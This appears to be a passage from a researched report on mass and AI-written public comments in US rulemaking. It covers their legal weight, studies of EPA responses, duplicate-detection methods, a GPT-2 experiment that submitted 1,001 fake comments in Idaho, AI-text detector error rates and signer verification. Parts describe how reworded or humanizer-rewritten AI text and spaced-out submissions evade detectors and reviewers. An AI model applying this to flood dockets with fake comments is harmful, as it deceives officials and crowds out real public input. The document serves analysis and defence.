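The first increase, about sixfold, ended seven years before ChatGPT. The second was more than fivefold, but seven of the ten years in the last period had passed before ChatGPT was widely available, and a ten-year average cannot show whether growth sped up after that. Generative AI may have added to the recent totals, but organisers were already producing very large numbers of comments with mailing lists and web forms.

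Part of the early growth in the figures came from agencies gradually moving their dockets to the website. The figures also leave out agencies with their own filing systems, so they don't include the 22 million net neutrality comments. They count published comments, which makes them more reliable than the submission counter that Marcum and Haddad inflated in 2026.

Marcum and Paine found that dockets with thousands of comments, once rare, are becoming more common. Two that passed 100,000 comments in 2026 concerned the terms of federal grants and how the census counts residents. Earlier versions of both rules had attracted few comments, but the new proposals were far more contentious. The first would give political priorities more weight than expert review in research grants, and the second would remove race and ethnicity from the census. Changes like these can draw many sincere comments, with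 or without AI.

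## Do large numbers of comments change decisions?

If decision-makers ignored the number of comments, the growth in large dockets would take up agencies' time but change few rules. Federal law doesn't require agencies to give weight to the number, and researchers who compared proposed rules with final ones found little sign that mass campaigns changed the rules. But legislators, elected board members and reporters can still give weight to a large number.

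### What the law says about the count

Marcum and Paine, whose earlier federal jobs included reading and answering comments, point out that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. They think a high count can still roughly indicate support or opposition, but that so many comments can make it hard to find the few that would help officials improve a rule.

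In 2017, critics wanted the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to postpone its net neutrality repeal because of the fake names in the docket. The FCC refused in its repeal order, saying that it had not relied on the comments in question and that they had "in no way impeded" its ability to identify and answer the material issues. It also said that no law required it to verify identities. It had earlier decided not to apply its own rules on false statements to rulemaking because it feared that disputes over truthfulness would discourage people from taking part.

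Ajit Pai, the commission's chairman, defended the decision in FCC letters to senators (2018). He wrote that if a tally settled policy, agencies would need "calculators performing a simple count" instead of commissioners. The commission did not give comments extra weight based on who sent them, so it had never spent the large sums needed to check names. Many letters editors, by contrast, would not consider a letter without a name they could check.

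Pai had reason to say this regardless of what had influenced the commissioners, because an agency that admits to counting comments gives its opponents an argument in court. His letters are therefore better evidence of the legal rule than of how the commission decided. The industry group had paid for millions of comments to give him cover, and the comments could have done that without appearing in the order.

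The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gave the number of comments a small role when it responded to several campaigns. It wrote that a rough estimate of comments for and against "may provide insight as to public interest in a topic", but that it had to decide on the facts and the law. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns in rulemaking, quotes the passage.

The relevance of public feeling also depends on the statute behind the rule. Mendelson gave examples in her statement on the Administrative Conference of the United States' recommendation, printed in its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021). An agency deciding whether an animal is endangered must assess its habitat and chances of survival, so public affection for the animal is not directly relevant. The Bureau of Land Management, by contrast, must balance recreation and scenery against mining and timber.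 In the early 2000s the Coast Guard planned live-fire zones for weapons practice on the Great Lakes. It considered them justified and low-risk, but eventually abandoned them. Mendelson thinks it would have learned how strongly the public objected sooner if it had seriously sought comments.

The Trump administration used the number of comments as a legal argument for repealing the Clean Power Plan, an EPA rule on greenhouse gases from power plants. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency makes decisions of vast "economic and political significance". The administration argued in court that the 4.3 million comments on the plan were evidence of political significance.

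Natasha Brunstein and Richard Revesz criticised this argument in *Regulatory Comments and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2021). In a 2000 tobacco case, the Supreme Court noted that the Food and Drug Administration had never received so many comments on any subject, but it left that fact out of its major questions analysis. The Trump administration was also inconsistent, since it defended its own net neutrality repeal, which had drawn more than five times as many comments as the power plant rule.

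Their strongest objection is that if a high comment count could help defeat a rule, its opponents would gain by flooding the docket. The comments would serve this purpose even if they praised the rule or weren't written by real people. The Supreme Court applied the major questions doctrine to the Clean Power Plan in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), but it relied on the plan's reach over the power industry and on Congress's refusal to enact something similar.

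### How EPA treated campaigns and other comments

Agencies' statements can't show whether numbers influence them, so researchers have compared what commenters asked for with what agencies did. Much of this work concerns EPA. Steven Balla, one of the consultants who wrote for ACUS, and his colleagues studied more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns aimed at EPA rules between 2012 and 2016. Their working paper, *Lost in the Flood?* (2019), concluded that EPA responded to the vast majority of the campaigns, but that the final rules showed little consistency with what the campaigners wanted.

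One of the researchers described the method in more detail in GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019). The team searched EPA's published responses for references to each comment, then compared the changes commenters requested with those EPA made on five points: regulated parties, substances, outcomes, dates, and monitoring and reporting standards.

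| | Mass campaigns | Comments from companies and organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Number examined | 720 | 417 |
| Share that EPA acknowledged | 81% | 79% |
| Average references in EPA's responses | 3 | 14 |
| Consistency between requested and actual changes | 26% | 42% |

EPA was about as likely to acknowledge a letter campaign as a company's comment, but it referred to the company's comment far more often. Length may explain part of the difference, because EPA tended to cite longer comments more and campaign letters averaged 223 words. One consumer group's comment on the Clean Power Plan, by comparison, contained 16 pages of data and recommendations.

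The gap in the last row is harder to interpret because the two groups wanted different things. Regulated companies often asked for later deadlines or lighter compliance duties, whereas most campaigns by advocates of regulation demanded stricter rules. EPA may have found it easier to extend a deadline than to tighten a whole rule, however many people asked. A match between a request and a change also doesn't prove influence, since EPA might have made the change anyway.

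An agency may also acknowledge a comment without changing the rule. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) summarises Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In that study, roughly two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the rule's text in response.

The comparison also doesn't show whether a huge campaign achieves more than a small one. The average EPA campaign had 10,487 submissions, but the median was 408, so a few very large campaigns raised the average. An official might reasonably ignore 408 copies of a letter but be troubled by half a million. Only two campaigns were that large, which is too few to support a general finding.

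### Following 12,243 obligations

Fan and Yao examined EPA's rules in finer detail by splitting each proposed rule into separate obligations, such as a deadline, a threshold or a duty to report, and following each one into the final rule. They used GPT-5, a language model, to help identify the obligations and to match comments to the obligations they addressed. Other software compared the proposed and final wording. The researchers checked samples of the results by hand. They counted an obligation as revised if EPA had edited it, changed its substance or dropped it.

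The researchers chose 36 rulemakings, favouring those that attracted a lot of attention, and found 12,243 proposed obligations in 29 of them. Commenters addressed only 684 of these obligations, and five or more commenters addressed 168. EPA revised 69.0 percent of those 168, compared with 51.5 percent of the other obligations.

This difference could arise even if the comments had no effect. A contentious rule may attract more comments and also change more for other reasons, such as a lawsuit or a White House review. Fan and Yao therefore compared obligations within the same rulemaking. The odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily addressed obligations, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so the data are compatible with a large increase, no effect or a small decrease.

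Other results also suggest that comments were not the main cause of revisions. Most of the obligations that EPA revised had attracted no comments. It dropped 210 obligations, and commenters had addressed only three of those.

The side commenters took also made no clear difference. EPA revised 62.3 percent of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3 percent of those that at least one supported. If officials had been following the balance of opinion, they should have revised the opposed obligations more often. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the two groups overlap because some obligations had both supporters and opponents.

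The study says little about form letters, for several reasons:

- A comment counted only if it addressed a particular obligation. Just 6,513 of the 70,075 comments did so, and a letter that simply urged EPA to protect wetlands would probably not have been among them.
- Five commenters were enough to put an obligation in the heavily addressed group. That threshold cannot show what happens when 50,000 people write.
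- The largest batch of near-identical letters among the comments that counted had 608 copies, far fewer than a big campaign sends.
- EPA often posts one letter to stand for thousands of identical ones, so a large campaign could appear in the data as a single comment.

The researchers checked whether repeated letters had produced their main result. About a third of the comments that addressed an obligation belonged to batches of near-identical texts. Counting each batch once widened the gap in revision rates from 17.5 to 21.0 percentage points, so the extra copies had not created it. We would expect this if the Brookings view were right, but the batches were too small to test that view properly. The check would also miss a campaign of AI-varied letters, because it would count each letter separately. Probably few of the comments in the study were of this kind, since they date from 2010 to 2022.

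### Legislators and boards

Judge-Lord objects to treating form letters and technical comments as rivals, because both can be part of the same lobbying effort. The Sierra Club's lawyers, for example, may file a long analysis while its digital team collects signatures on a short letter. Even if EPA cites only the analysis, the signatures may have helped.

Judge-Lord grouped commenters into coalitions and recorded, for a random sample of rules, whether each coalition got the outcome it wanted. There was little evidence that a public pressure campaign directly made a coalition more successful. But members of Congress were more likely to get involved when groups mobilised the public, and coalitions that mobilised more members of Congress did better. A campaign may therefore influence an agency indirectly, by drawing in legislators who oversee it.

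Public interest groups ran most of the pressure campaigns, but the legislators who got involved disproportionately sided with coalitions led by business. Judge-Lord warns that groups may choose when to campaign based on how likely they are to succeed. If they campaign mostly when they expect to lose, a comparison of outcomes would understate what their campaigns achieve.

Mendelson likewise writes in her statement that a large volume of comments can alert an agency to a rule's political context, including possible concern in Congress. If an official takes that warning seriously, the number of comments has affected what the official does, even though the official is not counting them as votes.

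Legislators may lawfully base decisions on how many constituents write to them. In 2020, Sarah Kreps ran an experiment with Douglas Kriner, later a co-author of the Brennan Center essay, that compared state legislators' replies to emails written by people and by GPT-3. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but the nearly equal reply rates suggest that even a language model of that period could usually pass as a constituent.

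Each legislator in the experiment received about five emails on average, too few to look like a campaign. The experiment also measured only replies, and an office may answer a letter politely without changing the legislator's position. The results therefore don't show whether 5,000 varied emails would persuade a legislator to contact an agency, or whether 5,000 copies of one email would do so just as well.

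Board members who vote on rules can also respond to the number of comments more freely than federal agency staff can. The Southern California air board, which rejected the gas appliance rules by seven votes to five, is the clearest recent example of a board that emails could have swayed, though other pressures may explain the result.

### A number for the newspapers

Reporters use the number of comments on a rule to show how much the public cares about it. Until September 2026, anyone could inflate that number on Regulations.gov by claiming to represent other people. Marcum and Haddad had shown that July how easy this was in a test on a Bureau of Land Management docket.

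The flaw mattered because reporters had already cited the figure of 500,000 comments on the federal grants proposal, about three times the true number. *Science* then reported that analysts doubted the figure.

Marcum and Haddad dated the repair by comparing archived copies of the website's code. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question from the form on September 4. Six days later it relabelled the total to show that it included unpublished comments. It did not correct the old figures, and in October the test docket still showed 1,037,743 comments received and 4,477 posted, while the grants docket showed 496,606 received and 164,654 posted.

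Marcum and Haddad also looked for signs that other people had used the flaw before they described it. They took a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed since January 2025 and compared the number of comments received with the number posted. For most rules the two numbers were close, but for a few they were not. A maintenance order for one Airbus model, a kind of rule that usually gets a handful of comments, showed 656,575 received and four posted. A Copyright Office rule about paying royalties showed 91,510 received and none posted. The researchers could not prove that anyone had inflated these totals, but they could think of no other explanation.

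An agency can have innocent reasons for posting far fewer comments than it receives. EPA received 121,798 comments on its 2026 proposal on federally protected waters but posted only 2,095. The posted comments included 47 that each represented a mass campaign, which probably accounts for much of the difference. ACUS advises agencies that post only one copy of a letter to include all the copies in any total they report, so a campaign's organisers can still cite the number received. The Indiana editor who printed the first form letter and ignored the rest gave organisers no such figure.

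A single letter, written without AI, could exploit the flaw. Now that the question is gone, an organiser who wants a high total has to submit more comments. Identical letters still raise the total as much as varied ones, so varying the wording helps the organiser only if somebody looks at the letters.

### Which decision-makers resemble an editor

Editors differed in how much the number of letters on each side affected what they printed. Patricia Graham preferred to print letters in the ratio in which they arrived, while the Register-Guard printed equal numbers on each side of the Iraq war regardless of the balance in its mail.

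Federal staff working on a technical rule are more like the Register-Guard's editors, since the amount of mail on each side is not supposed to affect the result. The EPA studies suggest that this mostly holds in practice for campaigns of ordinary size. The editors' experience is a fair guide to what repetition can achieve with these officials, and varying the wording should gain an organiser little while making more work for the staff. It is a weaker guide where an agency must weigh values under a statute, or where a politically appointed chairman wants public support for a decision already made.

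Legislators and elected board members are more like Graham. They have a stronger reason than she did to care how many letters they receive, because the people who write to them may also vote. They may discount identical letters, as editors did, but a language model can word each letter differently. The North Carolina commissioners discovered the false names on their pipeline emails only because they wrote back.

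Reporters who quote a docket's total have the least protection, even though they are journalists like the letters editors. A total alone gives them no repeated sentence to search for and no signer to telephone. They could at least compare it with the number of comments posted, as Marcum and Haddad did.

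## Can a campaign be recognised when every letter is worded differently?

Agencies can use the de-duplication software that ACUS recommends to search a whole docket for repeated wording, as editors did with their mail. If every letter is worded differently, an agency has to look for other signs, such as machine-written prose, shared arguments or odd patterns in how the letters arrived. These signs can reveal a campaign without showing whether the signers agree with the letters.

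### How software finds near-duplicates

A common method has three steps:

1. The software ignores capitals and punctuation and cuts each text into every run of, say, three consecutive words.
2. For each pair of texts, it counts the runs that both contain and divides by the number of distinct runs in the two texts together. The result is 100 percent if the runs are all the same and zero if the texts share none.
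3. It links every pair that scores above a chosen threshold and puts linked texts in one group.

Suppose a member of the birdwatching club writes, "Please do not drain the wetlands because herons nest there every spring." That sentence has 12 words and ten three-word runs, from "please do not" to "there every spring". The table compares it with three other letters.

| Second letter | Shared runs | Distinct runs | Overlap |
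|---|---|---|---|
| Please do not drain the wetlands because herons nest there every year. | 9 | 11 | 82% |
| Please do not drain the wetlands because ducks nest there every spring. | 7 | 13 | 54% |
| Every spring herons nest there, so please leave the marsh undrained. | 1 | 18 | 6% |

The first two letters each change one word. "Ducks" lowers the score more than "year" because it is in the middle of the sentence and so appears in three runs. One change lowers the score much less in a longer letter. In a letter of 223 words, the average for the EPA campaigns that Balla's team studied, replacing one word in the middle would still leave an overlap of 97 percent.

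The third letter is a paraphrase that shares only "herons nest there" with the original. An agency could catch it by lowering the threshold to 5 percent, but the software would then also link short letters whose only shared text is a stock phrase such as "thank you for the opportunity to comment".

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of federal dockets about AI, excluded mass campaigns by looking for exact copies and near-duplicates. Like Fan and Yao's check for repeated letters, this filter would miss a campaign in which AI worded each letter differently.

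### The interchangeable phrases of 2017

Analysts were using computers to group similar comments before anyone used AI to vary the wording. Sunlight Foundation's *One group dominates the second round of net neutrality comments* (2014) describes looking for groups of unusually similar texts in a 2014 net neutrality docket, then reading them to confirm that they shared boilerplate.

The 2017 docket was harder to analyse because one campaign had disguised its letters. Jeff Kao (HackerNoon, 2017) first removed exact copies from more than 22 million comments, leaving 2,955,182 different texts. He then converted each text into a list of numbers by averaging the numbers that represent its words. Words used in similar ways have similar numbers, so texts with similar meanings do too, even if their wording differs. Grouping similar texts produced nearly 150 groups, and fewer than 800,000 comments belonged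 to none of them.

The largest group in favour of the repeal was the 1.3 million letters that Schneier mentioned, almost all of them unique. When Kao lined them up, he saw that each sentence followed the same template across the letters, with synonyms filling the gaps. One sentence had eight gaps with at least three options each, which allows at least 3 to the power of 8, or 6,561, versions. Two such sentences would give about 43 million. Changing a word or phrase every few words also breaks most of the three-word runs, and Kao credited his success to grouping by meaning instead of matching text. He also found templates among comments against the repeal, including a set of around 100,000, according to Quartz.

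Kao assumed that the comments outside every group came from members of the public writing independently. In a random sample of 1,000 of these comments, he found only three that clearly supported the repeal. His assumption was fairly safe in 2017, but it isn't now that a language model can write each letter from scratch.

### Max Weiss's test in Idaho

In October 2019, Max Weiss submitted AI-written comments, each worded differently, on Idaho's proposal to change its Medicaid programme, an experiment he describes in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*. He further trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 18,896 comments about similar proposals in 17 other states, after replacing their place names with Idaho's. The model wrote 179,034 different comments. Weiss read about 2,000, kept the 1,001 that were most coherent and relevant, and had a program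 submit them over four days. They made up 55 percent of the 1,810 comments on the proposal.

Many of the comments raised points that an agency might have to answer, such as lost coverage or the cost of administering the new requirements. Some described invented experience, such as 35 years as a social worker. The website accepted 897 comments before it appeared to block Weiss's connection, and he sent the rest through other connections. He withdrew all 1,001 after the comment period ended.

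Weiss also paid people online to say whether a comment came from a human or a bot. He used the answers of 108 people who had correctly sorted at least five of six easy examples. Each judged 20 comments drawn from a pool of 50 by the bot and 50 by other commenters. They were right 49.63 percent of the time, no better than guessing. They answered "human" more often than "bot", so they recognised 67 percent of the human comments but only 31 percent of the bot's. Some of the human comments they mistook for the bot's still contained the words "Insert Comment Here", probably left over from an advocacy group's form.

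The test was hard for readers. Weiss had thrown out the clumsier half of the model's output, the comments were all under 500 characters, and readers saw them one at a time, whereas an official could compare them with the rest of the docket. The readers also had no particular experience of AI text, which hardly anyone had in 2019.

Models have improved a great deal since then, and an organiser would no longer need to discard half of their output. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that such people detect AI text accurately. But Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, cite several studies in which readers did little or no better than chance.

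University admissions staff fell in between. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked staff at a public policy master's programme to rate how likely AI was to have written each of up to 100 essays. Given one AI essay and one human essay, they would have rated the AI one as more suspicious about 70 percent of the time. That is much better than Weiss's readers did, but it would still produce thousands of mistakes in a large docket.

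### What AI-text detectors measure

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes one that uses a language model to calculate the probability of each word, given the words before it, and averages the logarithms of those probabilities. A high average suggests that a machine wrote the text, because language models tend to produce likely words. But people writing polite, conventional letters to an agency may also use likely words.

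Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero use neural networks trained on large collections of human and AI text. Pangram trains its network on human texts paired with closely matching AI texts, so that the network learns differences in style instead of subject.

General-purpose models can now also detect AI-written text without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 36,427 documents using a simple prompt. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the latest version of Pangram each caught 97 percent of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts known to be human-written, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, though the comparison did not favour its product.

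Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram, so an agency could afford to screen even a large docket.

Smaller tests have had similar results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts by recent models. But a sample of 200 is too small to distinguish an error rate of 1 percent from one of 0.01 percent, and that difference matters in a docket with thousands of human commenters.

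### Where detectors fail

AI detectors can miss text written by new models. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models rewrite abstracts of scientific papers and ran 400 rewrites by each model through the detector Pangram. It missed 6.5 percent of GPT-5's rewrites but 79.8 percent of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest model in the test. It wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. Pangram has since replaced the version they used, but a campaign organiser can also switch models, and an agency would not know how well its detector worked on the new one.

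The researchers also trained their own detectors, one for each of the 23 models. Each detector wrongly flagged about 1 percent of human abstracts. Together they wrongly flagged 11.9 percent, because a flag from any one detector was enough. The East Hampton Star also uses several detectors, so it runs the same risk of more false flags.

Detectors can also disagree about the same text. Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had classed as AI and half as human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had classed as AI and GPTZero classed as human.

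Short texts are also hard to classify. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) tested three freely available detectors on passages of 10 to 200 tokens, and none caught 80 percent of the AI text at any length. The researchers also set thresholds to flag 5 percent of human-written 200-token passages. On human-written 10-token passages, the same thresholds flagged 29 percent with one detector and 1 percent with another. They recommend setting a separate threshold for each length and letting detectors give no answer when the text is too short. Commercial detectors may do better, but the documents in Desai and colleagues' test averaged 751 words, more than three times the length of the average EPA campaign letter.

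Mixed authorship is even harder to detect. In a smaller sample, Desai and colleagues found that the leading general-purpose models recognised at least 95 percent of fully AI-written texts, but only 77 to 81 percent of texts in which AI had written or polished a person's ideas. The woman in East Hampton who gave a program her own notes belongs in the second group, as would many sincere commenters.

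Results for lightly edited text depend on the detector and on what counts as AI writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on human-written abstracts that AI had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64 percent of the edited abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and GPTZero flagged 38 percent, though neither flagged any of the originals. An agency that wanted to accept comments edited for grammar but refuse machine-written ones could not rely on a detector to tell them apart. In the same study, the detectors caught less than 4 percent of AI text that software had rewritten to look human.

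Older detectors were also biased against people writing in a second language. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes a test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 percent of 91 essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written. Newer detectors seem much better. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero flagged virtually no admissions essays from before ChatGPT, and they saw no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often.

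### How many flags would be wrong

Schnell points out that a score such as "98% AI-generated" could mean either the probability that AI wrote the text or the share of the text that resembles AI writing. An official cannot work out from the score alone how often flagged comments turn out to be human, because that also depends on how many comments in the docket are AI-written.

Take a docket of 20,000 comments and a detector that catches 95 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 1 percent of human text.

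| AI-written comments | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (one in ten) | 1,900 | 180 | 9% |
| 200 (one in a hundred) | 190 | 198 | 51% |

In both rows, the detector flags 95 percent of AI comments and 1 percent of human ones. But the second row has so many more human comments that slightly more of them are flagged than AI comments. If an official set aside every flagged comment, about half of those set aside would be human.

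Flags are much more reliable when the rate of false flags is lower. At 0.01 percent, roughly Gemini's rate on the older texts, the second docket would have two wrong flags among 192. But Gemini also flagged 0.5 percent of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classed as human. If all those flags were wrong and the same rate applied to the docket, about a third of the docket's flags would be wrong.

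A detector with a higher false positive rate would be useless in the second docket. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) reported a rate of 9.24 percent for a competitor, Originality.ai. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 1,830 comments and correctly flag at most 200. The figure is old and comes from a rival, but *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also found that Originality.ai flagged more human text than its main competitors.

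Web pages show the same effect. Pew Research Center ran a version of Pangram on 490,000 pages and found significant signs of AI in about 1 percent of .com pages from 2021 and 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT. By January 2026 the figure was 9.35 percent. On .gov pages, the share rose from about 0.3 percent to 0.76 percent. If the early flags were all mistakes and the error rate has not changed, about one in nine of the recent .com flags is wrong, compared with roughly four in ten on .gov. Some early flags may be correct, since Desai and colleagues found old web texts with AI summaries added later.

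Flags are more useful for estimating how much of a docket is AI text than for judging single comments. In the second row of the table, the detector flags 388 comments, or 1.94 percent. It would flag 1 percent if every comment were human, so the excess is 0.94 percentage points. The detector flags 95 percent of AI comments and 1 percent of human ones, a gap of 94 points, and dividing 0.94 by 94 gives the true AI share of 1 percent. This works only if the agency knows the detector's error rates for comments of that kind. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) used Pangram on government documents for a similar purpose, and advised reporting overall trends instead of making confident claims about individual documents.

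### What a flag leaves open

Even a perfect detector would only identify how someone produced a text. Those who regard help with wording as participation, as Mendelson does, would ask whether the signer exists and agrees with the text. Similarly, the Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020) said the fill-in-the-blank letters of 2017 were not necessarily fraudulent if a real person had chosen the words and signed a true name.

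Discounting comments flagged as AI-written would also affect some groups more than others. In the latest admissions cycle that Isley and colleagues studied, 69 percent of international applicants submitted at least one essay that was probably AI-written, compared with 39 percent of domestic applicants. If commenters behave similarly, an agency that discounted AI text would disproportionately discount comments from people who find English difficult, even if its detector never made a mistake. Officials might do this even without a policy, since the admissions staff in the study gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written.

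Desai and colleagues also asked the models who had come up with a text's ideas, and the best models were right about 90 percent of the time. Knowing who came up with the ideas would not settle the matter either, because people can adopt an argument that someone else suggested, as supporters of MoveOn and the Republican National Committee did.

Kao ran into the same limit in 2017. He could show that comments shared a template, but he had to ask the signers whether they had sent them, in a survey he described on HackerNoon. According to Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People* (2017), the survey went to a random sample of 450,000 commenters. Of those who replied about a comment supporting the repeal, 88 percent said they had not submitted it, compared with 4 percent for comments opposing it. Yet the New York attorney general later counted more than nine million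 fake comments against the repeal. The survey probably missed most of these because it was sent by email, and invented people could not reply.

### Signs that do not depend on wording

Grouping comments by argument can reunite a campaign's letters after software has reworded them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies use AI to sort comments by the issues they raise. The letter about herons in the wetlands and its paraphrase would then be in the same group despite their 6 percent overlap.

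Someone who likes herons may make the same argument as a wildlife club's letter campaign without ever having heard of the club. People who read the same news often reach the same conclusion, so a shared argument is weak evidence of a campaign. Hundreds of letters that make the same four points in the same order, or repeat the same mistaken figure, are stronger evidence. An organiser could easily produce such a pattern by giving a language model the same list of points for every letter.

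Timing is another clue. Thousands of comments filed in the same second, as in the net neutrality docket, suggest that a machine submitted them. But a surge over a few hours may only mean that a group has emailed its members. A program can also avoid a surge by spreading its comments out, as Weiss's did.

The records submitted with a comment may reveal more than its text. Pew Research Center (2017) found that 57 percent of the net neutrality comments came with duplicate or temporary email addresses, and that many names appeared thousands of times. In Idaho, the website seems to have reacted to the number of comments from one connection, while nothing in their text exposed them. Such records can also mislead, because many real people may share a connection or sending address, such as CiviClick's in Southern California. Weiss opposed blocking connections partly for this reason.

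These clues work best in combination, but they show only that someone organised a campaign, which is legal. If the birdwatching club sent its 4,000 AI-varied letters through an advocacy platform on the day of its newsletter, the letters would share arguments, timing and a sending address. The consultant's letters from invented supporters might look less suspicious if someone had spaced them out over time.

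## Checking who signed and disclosing who organised

Filing times, sending addresses and shared arguments can show an agency that somebody organised a batch of comments, but not whether the people named on the comments agreed to them or who paid for the campaign. To find out, the agency has to ask the signers or the organisers. It is less free than an editor to insist on an answer.

### What each check establishes

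An editor who phones a letter writer learns that someone by that name exists and stands behind the letter, which is more than an agency can learn from the quicker checks that are practical for a large docket.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Test that a human is present | A person, or capable software, completed the form | Someone typing other people's names, hired workers, AI agents |
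| Confirmation link sent by email | Somebody controls the mailbox | Invented signers with new mailboxes |
| Account tied to an identity document | The named person, or someone using her account, sent the comment | Borrowed or stolen accounts |
| Questions to a sample of signers | Whether those who answered had agreed to the comment | Everyone who was not asked or did not answer |

The usual test of whether a user is human is a puzzle or a box to tick, which stops simple scripts, but AI agents that can operate a web browser may now pass many such tests. Even a test that kept out all software would let through a person who typed in strangers' names, because it doesn't check whether the name belongs to the person typing it.

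In *Puppets or partners?*, a paper about organised posting on social media, Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) discuss stricter tests that record a user's typing rhythm or block pasting. They call these tests brittle because software would adapt to them. The tests could also penalise people who rely on AI to write, such as non-native speakers. The paper mentions RentAHuman.ai, a service through which AI systems hire people to carry out tasks. An organiser who hires people to fill in forms doesn't need software that can pass for a person.

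Email confirmation would help most against the use of real people's names without their consent. If a contractor copied someone's name and email address from a mailing list, that person would receive the confirmation link and could ignore it or complain. Confirmation would help less against invented people, since an organiser can create mailboxes for them.

Some planners favour lighter checks. Nader Afzalan, who founded a company called The Triangle and teaches at Berkeley, suggested to Planning Magazine that agencies ask for a ZIP code or ask about the commenter's stake in the decision, such as whether she cycles regularly if the subject is bike lanes. These questions may help a city separate residents from outsiders, but they would not stop a firm that buys consumers' details, because it already has their ZIP codes.

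Accounts tied to identity documents are the closest equivalent to the editor's telephone call, but they place the greatest burden on the public. They also show only who sent a comment, so if the birdwatching club's 4,000 members logged in and sent their AI-varied letters, every letter would pass.

### Five replies from 175 people

The South Coast air district used a method similar to the editor's to check the emails about its gas appliance rules. After examining language patterns and metadata, staff contacted roughly 175 of the people named on some 20,000 messages. They asked whether each person had submitted the comment or authorised someone else to send it, Government Technology reported. Asking about authorisation was sensible, because a willing supporter might have let an advocacy platform send the email for her. Five people replied, and three said they knew nothing about the comments.

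Three out of five is 60 percent, but five replies are too few to estimate the share of false messages precisely. If the five had been a random sample of all the signers, the 95 percent confidence interval for that share would run from roughly 15 to 95 percent, or from about 3,000 to about 19,000 of the 20,000 messages.

Even that range is too narrow, because the five people chose to reply. Someone who is angry to find her name on a letter may be more likely to reply than someone who sent it and has forgotten it, which would make the share of false messages look too high. Invented signers cannot reply, which would make that share look too low. The true share could be anywhere from under 2 percent of the 175, if all 170 people who didn't reply had agreed to their messages, to almost 99 percent, if none of them had.

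Sending more emails would have been an expensive way to get a better estimate. Measuring a share to within five percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 385 replies:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 385

The 0.5 assumes that half of the messages are false, which is the cautious choice because it requires the most replies. Only one person in 35 answered the district, so to get 385 replies it would have had to contact about 13,500 people (35 × 385), or about two-thirds of the whole campaign. The replies would still have come only from people who chose to answer.

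Staff could learn more by persistently telephoning a small random sample of signers. Suppose they picked 100, called until they had reached 80, and heard 48 denials. The share of false signatures among the 100 would then be between 48 and 68 percent, whatever the other 20 would have said. Sampling error would widen that range by about ten points on either side. To do this, an agency would need to collect telephone numbers, as editors do with every letter, because email addresses alone would not be enough.

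Sampling signers is much more useful for detecting false names in a campaign than for estimating how many there are. If 5 percent of the names belong to people who never agreed, honest answers from 59 randomly chosen signers would reveal at least one false name about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^59). If only 1 percent of the names were false, the same chance of detection would require 299 answers.

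By that standard, the district had already learned something important from three denials. Deciding what to do about the thousands of people it had not reached was harder. It could have asked the organiser for records of each signer's consent. But contractors can invent such records, as one did in the net neutrality campaign, so staff would still have had to check some of them with the people named.

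### Anonymous commenters and deterred ones

Most newspapers refuse anonymous letters, but many dockets accept anonymous comments. In California, people who comment at local public meetings also need not give a name or address and may use an alias, as the civil liberties group Oakland Privacy pointed out in a letter quoted by the state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The group thought that officials could not accurately decide which comments came from humans without invading the commenters' privacy. The First Amendment Coalition feared that a public body might declare someone to be an AI and leave her comment out of the record.

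Afzalan proposes checking people's identities first and then letting them comment anonymously. A nurse who criticised her hospital's safety record could hide her name from her employer, but the agency or its contractor would still have it. Kelly Hickler, a planner who co-wrote a guide to taking comments both online and in person, worries that the fear of leaks will discourage people from commenting.

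An agency could also judge anonymous comments only on their content, without checking who wrote them. The nurse's description of a faulty procedure might be useful without her name, since staff could investigate the procedure. Her name matters more if officials want to rely on her experience, or to know how many different people share her view.

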